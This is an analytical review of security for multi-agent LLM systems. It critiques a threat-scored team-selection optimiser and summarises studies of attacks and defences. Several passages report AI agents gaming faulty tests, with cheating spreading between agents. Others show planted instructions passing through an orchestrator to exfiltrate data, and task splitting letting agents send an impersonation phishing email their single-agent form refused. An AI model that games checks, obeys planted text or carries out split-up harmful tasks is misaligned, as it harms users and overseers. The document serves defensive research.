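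Scores based on past performance can help even a team with a hostile majority. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams of five with three hostile members. After each question, a judge graded the team's answer, and the system raised or lowered each member's score according to its contribution. Weighting answers by these scores raised accuracy on school maths from 65% to 75.5% for agents running Qwen2.5, but lowered it in one of the other combinations of model and task. This supports the trust scores in Jamshidi's proposal, but only for attacks that spoil the answer, because an agent that leaked the customer table while writing a correct summary would get a good grade.

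### Thirteen configurations under attack

Hagag and colleagues ran the most direct test of the premise. They gave the same harmful requests to 13 configurations in three environments, changing only the architecture. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate web pages, including phishing and fraud. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code, and OS-Harm has 44 harmful tasks on a simulated desktop. The researchers also measured how well each configuration did on harmless tasks.

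One configuration was a single agent with all the tools. Three paired an orchestrator with one executor, which received a rough goal, a detailed plan, or one action at a time. Three were stars with two, three or four specialists. Two had no orchestrator and connected four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four were versions of the four-specialist star and mesh in which the agents had more access to earlier reasoning and actions.

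Each attempt ended in one of four ways: the system refused at the planning stage, refused after handing out the work, took some harmful actions without completing the objective, or completed the harmful objective. For a single GPT-4o agent on BrowserART, the shares were 75%, 1%, 14% and 10%. Counting only completed attacks would have missed the 14% of attempts in which the agent did part of the damage.

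These are the GPT-4o results for the nine configurations without extra memory:

| Configuration | BrowserART: harm completed | BrowserART: harmless tasks done | RedCode-Gen: harm completed | RedCode-Gen: harmless tasks done | OS-Harm: harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| One executor, rough goal | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
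| One executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| One executor, step by step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, 2 specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, 3 specialists | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Star, 4 specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain, 4 specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, 4 specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

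The number of agents is a poor predictor of these results. The star with three specialists (counting its orchestrator), the chain and the mesh all have four agents, but their rates on BrowserART were 27%, 16% and 7%. The most dangerous team on that benchmark had only three agents. In RedCode-Gen, adding specialists to the star seemed to reduce the harm, from 25.6% to 17.5%, though every team still did worse than the single agent.

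Some of the gaps are too small to rely on. The difference between 10% and 31% on 100 tasks is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 5% and 10% could easily be. The order of the three specialist teams on BrowserART could easily be chance too. The apparent benefit of more specialists on RedCode-Gen is based on 41 completed tasks against 28, and the 4.5% on OS-Harm is only two tasks.

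Hagag and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to which agents see the whole task. One BrowserART request was to send a company manager an email that impersonates a vendor and asks for confidential project details. The single agent refused. In the star, the specialists received only separate instructions to fill in the address, subject and text and to click "Send", and they sent the email. In the mesh, each agent can see the goal and refuse. The chain did worst on RedCode-Gen, perhaps because the design agent makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification before it reaches the coding agent.

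This can't be the full explanation, because the orchestrator always sees the full request. On BrowserART, 94% of attempts ended in a refusal at the planning stage when the orchestrator had one executor and a rough goal to hand over, but only 40% did when it had two specialists. Something about dispatching specialists made GPT-4o less likely to refuse. Its instructions told it to work out the next dispatch and never mentioned safety, which may have kept it focused on the next click. If so, adding a sentence about safety to the orchestrator's instructions might recover some of the lost refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

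Stronger models were much less sensitive to architecture. On BrowserART, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks in any configuration, and Claude Sonnet 4 never more than 7%, while Qwen3-VL went from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. On RedCode-Gen, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks alone or in any star, and at most 1.2% in the other configurations. Desktop tasks were an exception, with GPT-5.4 completing 11.4% of the harmful ones alone, 15.9% with one executor and 6.8% with four specialists. With 44 tasks, these differences may be noise, but they don't support the idea that a single agent is always safest. The large effects in the table come from GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, so they are a poor guide to what a team of current models would do.

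The study also covers only direct misuse, in which the user is the attacker. It didn't test planted instructions, hostile agents inside the team, or dedicated safety measures such as monitors. An agent that sees a hostile user's whole request can recognise it and refuse. Showing an agent the whole of the supplier's file could instead make it less safe, because the agent would then see the planted line and might obey it.

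### How trouble spreads from agent to agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied planted instructions in teams of agents. They started from CaMeL, a defence for single agents that splits the work between two models. The planning model sees only the user's instruction and writes a program that determines which tools the agent will call. A second model, without tools, reads the untrusted text. A planted instruction can corrupt what the second model writes, but can't add a step to the program.

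The researchers then asked a team of three agents, each with this protection, to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants in a database. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator safely treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into its own instruction to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated everything in the orchestrator's instruction as trusted, so it included the email to the outside address in its program.

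Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two agents and a source of untrusted text, some user request will let that text influence an agent's plan, unless the system controls what passes between the agents. Without that control, a system loses its guarantee against such influence when it goes from one agent to two, and adding more agents makes no further difference to the guarantee.

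Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads text that came from a tool. On average across five models, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. But on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting the agents individually lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

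Bad behaviour can also spread without a planted instruction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code can't pass. The rules forbade special tricks to pass tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

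Vaid's experiments separate the effect of team size from the effect of what members can see. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

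Rejecting cheats didn't stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A designer who adds a checker to the conservative team should therefore also consider hiding rejected work. Vaid proposes this step but didn't test it.

The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The task was also narrow. Passing a broken test isn't the same as leaking data, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

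Less controlled cases look similar. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents working on mathematical proofs shared a library that automatically stored every accepted proof, and agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents picking up exploits from a message board, but says it is unclear how strongly the exploits spread, because agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

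### Other ways to be conservative

A smaller team is one way to limit harm. An operator could also keep the team and change its tools, permissions, instructions, memory or messages.

Removing a tool from the whole team rules out the harms that need it, as with the supplier's file, but dividing the tools among agents leaves those harms possible because the team still has every tool. In the four-specialist star on BrowserART, each specialist could perform only one kind of action, but the orchestrator could combine those actions, and the rate of completed harm still tripled.

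*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested several protective measures one at a time in a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its role, which included corrupting an answer as well as misusing a tool.

| Measure | Attack in user's input | Attack in tool outputs | Attack in agents' messages | Attack on orchestrator's coordination |
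|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Narrower permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Cleaning text at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Monitoring who messages whom | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |

Narrower permissions did little to stop attackers from influencing agents, but they blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role. The attacks that still succeeded presumably didn't involve such tool use. Narrower permissions may therefore still be the better choice for a threatening query, since an odd summary does less damage than stolen data.

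Two of the other results are puzzling. The cleaning step inspected every message between agents but made no difference to attacks in those messages. Signing almost eliminated those attacks, even though a signature proves only who sent a message and an agent fooled by a planted line can still sign what it sends. The models tested were also old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so the table is better evidence that each measure suits particular attacks than of how well any measure works now.

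Changing an agent's instructions costs little and can make it much safer or much less safe. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email agents under 10 sets of standing instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from under 1% when the instructions put security first to 97% when they stressed efficiency. Vaid also found that 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

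But stricter wording can make models less accurate. Telling models to check whether a sender's domain matched the link in the email worked well until attackers registered matching domains, which cut the share of phishing caught by up to half. Models that already did well with general safety advice caught up to 19 percentage points less when Litvak gave them narrow rules. Strictness also causes false alarms, and when Litvak penalised false alarms, only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and instructions still looked fit for use. A general instruction to be suspicious seems better for the conservative team than a checklist, which an attacker can learn to satisfy.

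The evidence for separate memory depends on the threat. Hagag and colleagues found no consistent benefit from separate or shared memory against hostile users. When GPT-4o agents could see each other's full history, completed harm on RedCode-Gen rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star topology but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. Separate memory looks much better against copied behaviour. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline.

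An operator can also cut a suspicious agent's links while the team is working. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's response into a list of numbers, uses a small neural network to compare the agents, and disconnects those that differ most from the rest. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it relies on most of the team being uncompromised. If one planted line has fooled four of five agents, the method may disconnect the one that wasn't fooled.

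### Ranking configurations by measurement

Jamshidi's method estimates each agent's exposure with a formula. A designer who wants to know which configurations are safer has to attack them.

Part of the ranking can be done without experiments by listing the worst things each team of agents could do with its combined tools, such as sending data outside or deleting records. The list should include what one agent can make another do.

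The remaining comparisons require running the same attacks against every candidate, with the models the system uses. The candidates should include a single agent and the full team without its dangerous tools. If the proposed conservative team differs from the broad one in size, tools and instructions, the designer won't know which change was responsible for a good result. Changing one thing at a time, as Hagag and colleagues mostly did, avoids this problem.

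Configurations need a separate ranking for each kind of attack, because a designer can only use the threat estimate if they know which configuration suits which threat. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a possible starting set of six types of attack on four-agent teams. Three come through the user's request or a tool's output, and the other three come from compromised agents within the team. An average over all six would hide the fact that a configuration stops hostile users but fails against planted text.

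Tests should also let the attacker adapt to each configuration. Attacks written for a single agent may fail against a mesh only because nobody has tried to write good ones for the mesh. In Litvak's study, the domain-matching instructions worked very well against the original attacks but less well once the attacks changed.

Small samples can easily produce a wrong ranking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 5%, a designer needs about 430 attacks on each configuration, although running identical attacks on both can reduce that number. Detecting a difference between 10% and 31% takes only about 55. A configuration that survives all of 100 attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

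A designer then has to consider safety alongside the benign success rate, the share of harmless tasks the system completes correctly. The designer can drop any configuration that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, this rules out 11 of the 13 configurations, counting the versions with extra memory, and the single agent is among those eliminated. The two that remain are the orchestrator with a step-by-step executor, which completes 3% of harmful tasks and 92.9% of harmless ones, and the mesh with shared memory, which completes 8% and 97.6%.

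On RedCode-Gen, the single agent had the lowest rate of completed harm of all 13 configurations. It completed 9.4% of the harmful coding tasks, compared with 25% for the step-by-step executor, which was the safest configuration in the browser. A designer who ranked the configurations in the browser and then used the safest one for coding would have made the system less safe. With GPT-5.4 the choice would hardly have mattered, so a change of model is also a reason to rank the configurations again.

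## Turning a threat score into a choice of agents

Attacking each configuration shows which are safer, but the system still needs a rule that picks a configuration for each query. The simplest rule is a gate, which sends suspicious queries to one agent and everything else to another.

### A gate with two exits

*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) builds a gate from four agents. An orchestrator reads the query and labels it safe or unsafe. Safe queries go to a responder, which is an ordinary language model. Unsafe queries go to a deflector, which returns a standard refusal. The fourth agent, the evaluator, reads the query and the responder's answer. If the answer looks unsafe, the query goes back to the orchestrator for a second decision.

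The deflector is an extremely conservative configuration. Its only input is a flag for whether the question is multiple-choice, so an attacker can't manipulate it through the wording of the query. They have to manipulate the orchestrator and the evaluator instead.

The researchers tested the gate on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak attempts on which a lower score is better, and on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The underlying model was Llama-3-8B, which is small and now old.

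| Defence | StrongREJECT score | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a guard model) | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Circuit Breaker (retrains the model) | 0.022 | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Self-Reminders (adds a safety reminder to the prompt) | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |

AegisLLM halved the harmful score with almost no extra refusals. Llama Guard 3 did equally well on the attacks but raised more false alarms. Part of the gate's advantage may come from tuning, since Cai and colleagues adjusted the agents' instructions on samples from the same two collections. In a separate test on the 15 strongest attacks, the gate refused 73% of attempts after tuning on examples of all 15, and 61% after tuning on examples of five.

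A second result, AegisLLM's low accuracy on WMDP, mostly measures how often the gate flags a question. WMDP is a set of four-option questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. AegisLLM cut accuracy from 47–71%, depending on the subject, to 24–27%, which the paper presents as near-perfect "unlearning". But the deflector answers multiple-choice questions at random, and random guessing scores 25%. Before tuning, the gate flagged 67.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Guessing on those and answering the rest at the model's usual 47.2% accuracy would give 32.3% overall, close to the measured 31.7%. The model behind the gate still has the knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the gate can use it.

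The researchers' worked example also shows the drawback of a gate that can only refuse. A user asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The responder explains a standard framework for describing attacks, but the evaluator blocks the answer, so the user gets nothing. The block looks like a false alarm to me, as it would to any security student.

 A gate can send suspicious queries to a small working team instead, so that a false alarm costs the user less.

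### Where the threshold belongs

AegisLLM's orchestrator outputs only a yes or a no. If the system has a probability *p* that the query is hostile, the designer can work out when switching to the conservative team pays:

p × L × (a₁ − a₂) > (1 − p) × B

where L is the loss from a successful attack, a₁ and a₂ are the attack success rates of the broad and conservative teams, and B is the cost of sending a harmless query to the conservative team.

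Suppose a false alarm wastes $5 of an employee's time, a stolen customer table costs the firm $10,000, and the conservative team lowers the attack success rate by 30 percentage points. Switching to that team saves money on average once *p* exceeds about 0.17%. The detector in the earlier example raised *p* to 15% for flagged queries and lowered it to 0.1% for the rest, so the firm should switch only for flagged queries.

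With a loss of $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.03%, and the conservative team is the better choice even for unflagged queries. With a loss of $50, the threshold rises to 25%, and a flag isn't enough to justify switching to the conservative team. In either case the firm should use the same team for every query, so estimating the threat has no benefit. Matching the team to the threat helps only when the threshold is between the two probabilities the detector can produce.

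The calculation requires a probability, but many detectors' scores aren't probabilities, so the operator first has to check how often past queries in each score range turned out to be hostile.

### How SGTO-MAS scores a team

Jamshidi's method chooses among all the teams that a pool of 20 agents allows. The pool has ten reasoners, four verifiers, three tool agents and three planners. The method starts from the four threat estimates (for prompt injection, hallucination propagation, unsafe tool use and data leakage) and their weighted sum Ω, then calculates an exposure for each agent:

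Eᵢ = μ₁φ₁vᵢ₁ + μ₂φ₂vᵢ₂ + μ₃φ₃vᵢ₃ + μ₄φ₄vᵢ₄

where each φ is a threat estimate, each μ is the weight on that threat, and each v is the agent's vulnerability to it.

With a threat vector of (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and weights of 0.25 each, a mail agent with vulnerabilities of (0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9) has an exposure of 0.43. A checker without tools, with vulnerabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.1), has an exposure of 0.125. This is a sensible way to distinguish agents if someone has measured their vulnerabilities.

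The next formula gives each agent a security suitability, Tᵢ / (1 + Eᵢ), where T is its trust score. If both agents have a trust of 0.8, the mail agent gets 0.56 and the checker 0.71. With weights that add up to 1, exposure can never do more than halve an agent's suitability. But the point is moot, because suitability never enters the objective that the program maximises:

F(team) = α × attack suppression + β × trust + γ × past compatibility + η × past quality − δ × hallucination risk − ε × tool-misuse risk − ζ × leak risk − κ × total cost − ψ × number of agents

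The Greek letters are fixed weights whose values Jamshidi doesn't publish. Attack suppression, the average of (1 − Eᵢ)Tᵢ over the team, is the only term that depends on the query's threat. The three risk terms use fixed ratings for each agent, so leak risk gets no extra weight when a query looks like data theft.

Jamshidi intends high-risk queries to go to agents with higher trust scores, but the formula can favor agents with lower ones. Suppose two verifiers compete for one place, and both have a vulnerability of 0.5 to every threat. The first has a trust of 0.9 and a quality of 0.4, and the second has a trust of 0.6 and a quality of 0.95. The weights on attack suppression, trust and quality are all 1, and the verifiers are otherwise equal.

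| All four threat estimates | Exposure of each | Score of the more trusted verifier | Score of the less trusted verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.155 | 2.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.975 | 2.000 |

The formula selects the more trusted verifier when the threat is low but not when it is high. This is because it multiplies trust by (1 − E), so trust counts for less as the threat rises. A higher threat does favour less vulnerable agents, which is useful if the agents differ in vulnerability. To favour trusted agents as well, a designer could set a minimum trust score that rises with Ω.

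Jamshidi also gives a longer objective, described as final, which adds a reward for "collective intelligence" and penalties for groupthink and an unbalanced mix of roles. But the optimisation problem later in the paper and the definition of the fitness recorded in the experiments both use the shorter objective. The longer one would be hard to use for choosing a team because it depends on how similar the agents' responses are, and there are no responses until the system has picked a team and run it.

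### The exposure cap

The program can only pick teams with at least one reasoner, one verifier and one tool-capable agent. The agents' total cost and total exposure must each stay under a separate cap.

The exposure cap comes closest to achieving the proposal's aim. Jamshidi doesn't publish the cap's value, so the table below uses 1.0 for illustration, with every threat weight set to 0.25 and every vulnerability to 0.5.

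| Threat vector | Exposure per agent | Agents that fit under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 20 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.125 | 8 |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.25 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.4 | 2 |

A query that looks harmless can use every agent in the pool, while one that raises several suspicions can use only four. The cap also allows more agents when they are less vulnerable. For example, it would allow eight checkers with an exposure of 0.125 each, but only two mail agents with an exposure of 0.43 each.

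The other two rows show problems. A query that is certainly a prompt injection still gets eight agents, because exposure is a weighted sum, which gives it the same weakness as Ω. In the last row, only two agents fit but the role requirements set a minimum of three, so no team is allowed. Jamshidi describes a repair step that adds and removes agents until a team meets every constraint, but this can't work when no such team exists. The system needs a fallback for these queries, such as refusing them or asking a person.

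The requirement for a tool-capable agent is a problem even when enough agents fit. Jamshidi restricts the tool agents to pre-approved operations and describes the requirement as a safety gate. But for the supplier's file, the safe team was the one that could not reach the database or send mail. The requirement should apply only to tasks that need a tool.

A cap on the sum also doesn't account for dangerous combinations. The database agent and the mail agent are much more dangerous together than two mail agents, but both pairs use the same share of the cap if all the agents have equal individual exposures. A designer has to forbid such pairs with a separate rule.

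### Why a low threat doesn't produce a large team

The cap allows a large team for a harmless query, but the objective does little to favor one. Trust, quality and attack suppression are averaged over the agents, and compatibility over pairs of agents, whereas cost and headcount increase with every added agent.

If a team of *K* agents has an average merit of *M*, adding an agent with merit *m* changes the average by (*m* − *M*)/(*K* + 1). Adding an agent with a merit of 0.7 raises the average by 0.025 in a team of three that averages 0.6, and by 0.01 in a team of nine with the same average. If each extra agent adds a penalty of 0.03, neither addition is worthwhile. An agent that is only as good as the team's average doesn't raise it at all, even if a second opinion would have caught a mistake.

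The program will therefore tend to choose the best agent for each required role and perhaps one or two more, however low the threat. This fits the average of about four agents that Jamshidi reports. The longer objective wouldn't change this tendency much, because its rewards for diversity and synergy are averages too.

This also limits what the cap can do. With the illustrative numbers above, each agent's exposure is half of Ω, so at most 2/Ω agents fit. If the objective alone favors four agents, the cap doesn't change the team's size until Ω passes 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.67 it reduces the team to three, and above 0.67 it allows no team. The policy would be almost the same as always using four agents.

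To get broad teams at low threat, the objective has to reward breadth directly. One way is to replace its headcount penalty with

b(1 − Ω) ln K − cK

where *b* sets the value of additional agents, *c* is the penalty for each, and the logarithm makes each new agent worth less than the last. Leaving the other terms aside, this is largest at K = b(1 − Ω)/c. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.02, the best size is nine agents at Ω = 0.1, five at 0.5 and three at 0.7. The value of *b* should come from measuring how much extra agents improve the answers. If they mostly repeat each other's mistakes, *b* should be close to zero and a small team is right at every threat level.

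### Averages that hide a dangerous agent

The choice between an average and a sum also determines whether the objective counts an additional agent as an added risk. The table shows the risk of a leak for four teams, assuming that agents leak independently and that the whole team leaks if any one agent does.

| Team | Average risk | Sum of risks | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a risk of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% |
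| The same agent and three with no risk | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Four agents with a risk of 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.4 | 34% |
| Eight agents with a risk of 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.8 | 57% |

An optimiser that penalises the agents' average risk can offset a dangerous agent by adding harmless ones. It also applies the same penalty to four slightly risky agents as to eight.

Jamshidi's objective averages the risks of hallucination, tool misuse and leakage over agents. The paper's separate threat model also averages leakage risk, but it sums tool-misuse risk over agents. It sums hallucination risk over pairs of agents to represent mistakes spreading from one agent to another. Adding an agent with a small tool-misuse risk can therefore lower the tool-misuse risk in the objective while raising it in the threat model.

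Of these, only the sum over pairs reflects the paper's main argument against large teams, that trouble spreads between agents. It would make the risk grow roughly with the square of the team's size, but the objective doesn't include it. For harms that a single agent can cause, the natural measure is the chance that at least one agent fails, adjusted for agents' tendency to fail together.

### Searching with gorillas

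The program searches for a good team with a method based on the Gorilla Troops Optimizer. In *Artificial gorilla troops optimizer*, Abdollahzadeh, Soleimanian Gharehchopogh and Mirjalili (2021) modelled the optimizer on the group life of gorillas. Each "gorilla" is a candidate solution, and the best one is the silverback. *A Labor Division Artificial Gorilla Troops Algorithm for Engineering Optimization* describes the original optimizer's three exploratory moves (to an unknown place, to a known place, and towards other gorillas) and two exploitative ones (following the silverback and competing for females).

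Jamshidi keeps one move of each kind:

exploration: X ← X + r(X_random − X)

exploitation: X ← X + β(X_best − X)

Here X is a list of 20 numbers, one for each agent. After each move, the program applies a sigmoid function to each number and selects the agents whose result is above 0.5, meaning those whose original number was above zero.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the program keeps the original numbers for the next move or replaces them with ones and zeros. If it replaces them, an agent with a 1 in one team and a 0 in the other gets a number between 0 and 1 after any step smaller than 1. The program selects any agent whose number is above zero, so each move would select every agent that was in either team, and only the repair step could remove any.

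A higher threat makes the random steps larger, as described earlier, and it also weakens the pull towards the best team:

pull = β₀(1 − Ω)

where β₀ is the normal strength. At Ω = 0.9, the pull is 10% of its normal strength and the random steps are 190% of their normal size. The "trusted local refinements" that Jamshidi describes for high-risk queries would need a stronger pull and smaller steps. The pseudocode differs again, since it weakens the pull but leaves the random steps unchanged.

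Reversing both adjustments would match the description, but it would be better if the search didn't depend on the threat score. A dangerous query is no reason to search less thoroughly. A higher threat score should instead make the objective and the constraints more cautious, since they determine what counts as a good team.

With only 20 agents, the swarm isn't necessary. The role requirements allow 859,320 teams before the caps rule any out, and the swarm evaluates at most 620 candidates in its 30 rounds. An ordinary computer could score all of them within seconds, which would guarantee finding the best team under the objective and give the same answer every time. Exhaustive search stops being practical at around 40 or 50 agents, and at that size the swarm should be tested against simpler methods.

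There are reasons to doubt methods of this kind. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024) notes earlier findings that many of them perform very similarly. Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 optimisation methods and found that 47 were biased towards the centre of the search space, where many standard test problems have their solution. The gorilla method wasn't among the 90, so the study doesn't show whether it has this bias.

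### Combining the answers

Once the chosen agents have responded, Jamshidi's method gives each response a score:

score = ξ₁ × trust + ξ₂ × agreement with the other responses + ξ₃ × quality − ξ₄ × estimated risk

The system returns the response with the highest score, or merges several of the best.

Rewarding agreement is risky when the agents share a weakness. Suppose a planted line fools three of four agents into giving the same wrong answer, while the fourth answers correctly. Each fooled agent agrees with two of the other three, for an agreement of 0.67, while the fourth has an agreement of 0. If the fourth has a trust of 0.9 and the others 0.6, and trust and agreement each have a weight of 1, the fooled agents each score 1.27 and the fourth scores 0.9. The system can choose the right answer only if the quality or risk estimates offset the 0.37 gap.

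Jamshidi also defines a trust-weighted measure of agreement, but it describes the team as a whole. The response score uses a plain average of agreement, so an untrusted agent's support counts as much as a trusted one's. Weighting that average by trust is an easy fix, although it wouldn't change the result in this example. It is also unclear what agreement means when a planner returns a plan and a verifier returns a validity score.

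No way of combining answers can undo an action. If the mail agent has already sent the customer table when the responses arrive, giving its response a low score doesn't reverse that.

### Updating trust

After each query, the system updates the trust score of every agent that took part:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ)(S − R)

S measures how well the agent complied with its rules, and R is a weighted penalty for hallucination, unsafe tool use, leaks and following malicious instructions. The result is always between 0 and 1.

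Ebrahimi and colleagues use a different rule:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

where η sets the speed of learning and the reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. Their preferred measure of contribution is the Shapley value, which compares the result with and without an agent across all possible subsets of the team. This takes too many runs when agents talk to each other, so a language model then reads the conversation and estimates the contributions. The agents never see these estimates, which makes them harder to game.

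Jamshidi's rule is better for security because it penalises leaks directly, but it requires a way to detect them. It may also restore trust too quickly. With λ = 0.9, an agent with a trust of 0.9 that gets the worst possible scores (S = 0 and R = 1) falls only to 0.71, and it is back above 0.9 after eleven perfect queries. An agent could leak the customer table once in every dozen queries and keep its trust between about 0.7 and 0.9. A serious breach should instead set an agent's trust to zero until a person has investigated.

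New agents present the opposite problem. Jamshidi defines a corrected trust score that starts at zero and approaches the ordinary score as an agent gains experience, but the objective and the response score both use the uncorrected version. Using the corrected score would stop the system from relying on unproven agents, but it would also make it hard for them to build up trust, since only agents that take part have their scores updated. An operator could try new agents on harmless test queries first.

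The pseudocode also initialises the trust scores at the start of each query. That would erase all history, so it is presumably a slip.

### An optimiser or a table

A designer could replace all of this with a short table. For the office assistant, it might be:

| Threat score | Agents | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | All eight | Customer database, web and outgoing mail |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Two readers, database agent, writer, checker | Attached files and customer database, nothing outside the firm |
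| Above 0.6 | One reader, one checker | Attached files only |

*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a similarly simple rule for individual actions. Before an agent acts, the system estimates the risk and then allows, holds or blocks the action. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps.

The table's main advantage is that someone can test it. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% takes roughly 430 attacks per configuration, so testing three configurations takes about 1,300 runs for each kind of attack. Nobody can do this for 859,320 possible teams, so an optimiser will often choose a team that nobody has attacked. The operator then has to rely on the formula, and this one responds to trust in the wrong direction and uses an average that hides dangerous agents. Such errors are much easier to spot in a table, where a reviewer will notice if the mail agent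 appears in the bottom row.

A table is also easier to audit after an incident, because the threat score and the table's version are enough to reconstruct which agents took part. With the optimiser, an investigator also needs every agent's trust score at the time and the random numbers the swarm used. Jamshidi logs the threat and trust scores, which helps, but the same query may still get a different team later if the trust scores have changed.

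Delay matters less, since looking up a row takes no noticeable time and the optimiser isn't very slow either. Jamshidi reports an average of about 24 seconds per query with the optimiser and about 23 with randomly chosen agents, so the language models probably account for most of the wait.

The optimiser has some advantages over a table based on a single score. It can drop an agent as soon as trust in it falls sharply, and it can handle a pool of agents that changes every week. The table also treats every kind of threat alike, although a designer can fix this with separate rows for injection, leakage and jailbreaks.

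An operator could combine the two by running a corrected optimiser offline to propose a few teams for each row, attacking those teams, and putting the best ones in the table. While the system is running, the only automatic change would be to remove an agent that has misbehaved. Removing an agent takes away its tools, but it can also take away the checker that was catching the others' mistakes, so the operator should test the reduced teams as well.

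## When risky tasks get more agents instead of fewer

Jamshidi wants dangerous-looking queries to go to fewer agents. Other designers add agents as the stakes rise, so that the extra agents can review an action before or after the system takes it. The most direct example is Dynamic Tiered AgentRunner. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes it running on a commercial platform that chain businesses use to manage schedules, training and other operations.

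### Three tiers of review

An orchestrator assigns each task to one of three tiers. In the Light tier, a worker agent plans the task and a tool gateway carries out the plan. The gateway is ordinary software, and agents can reach the company's data only through it. It checks each tool call's format and risk level, the user's permissions, whether the call stays within the right brand and location, and whether it repeats an earlier call. The gateway holds medium- and high-risk calls until a person approves them.

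The Standard tier is for writes (changes to stored data) and tasks with several steps. It adds a critic, which is a separate call to a language model with more cautious instructions. The critic reads the plan before anything runs and can approve it, send it back for revision, reject it, ask the user, or move the task up a tier.

The Full tier is for bulk changes and tasks that span multiple brands or locations. It adds a verifier, which checks the result against criteria the orchestrator set at the start, and a recovery agent, which proposes repairs when something goes wrong.

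The orchestrator's choice depends on a risk score:

R = 0.35 × operation + 0.25 × objects + 0.25 × cross-domain + 0.15 × past failures

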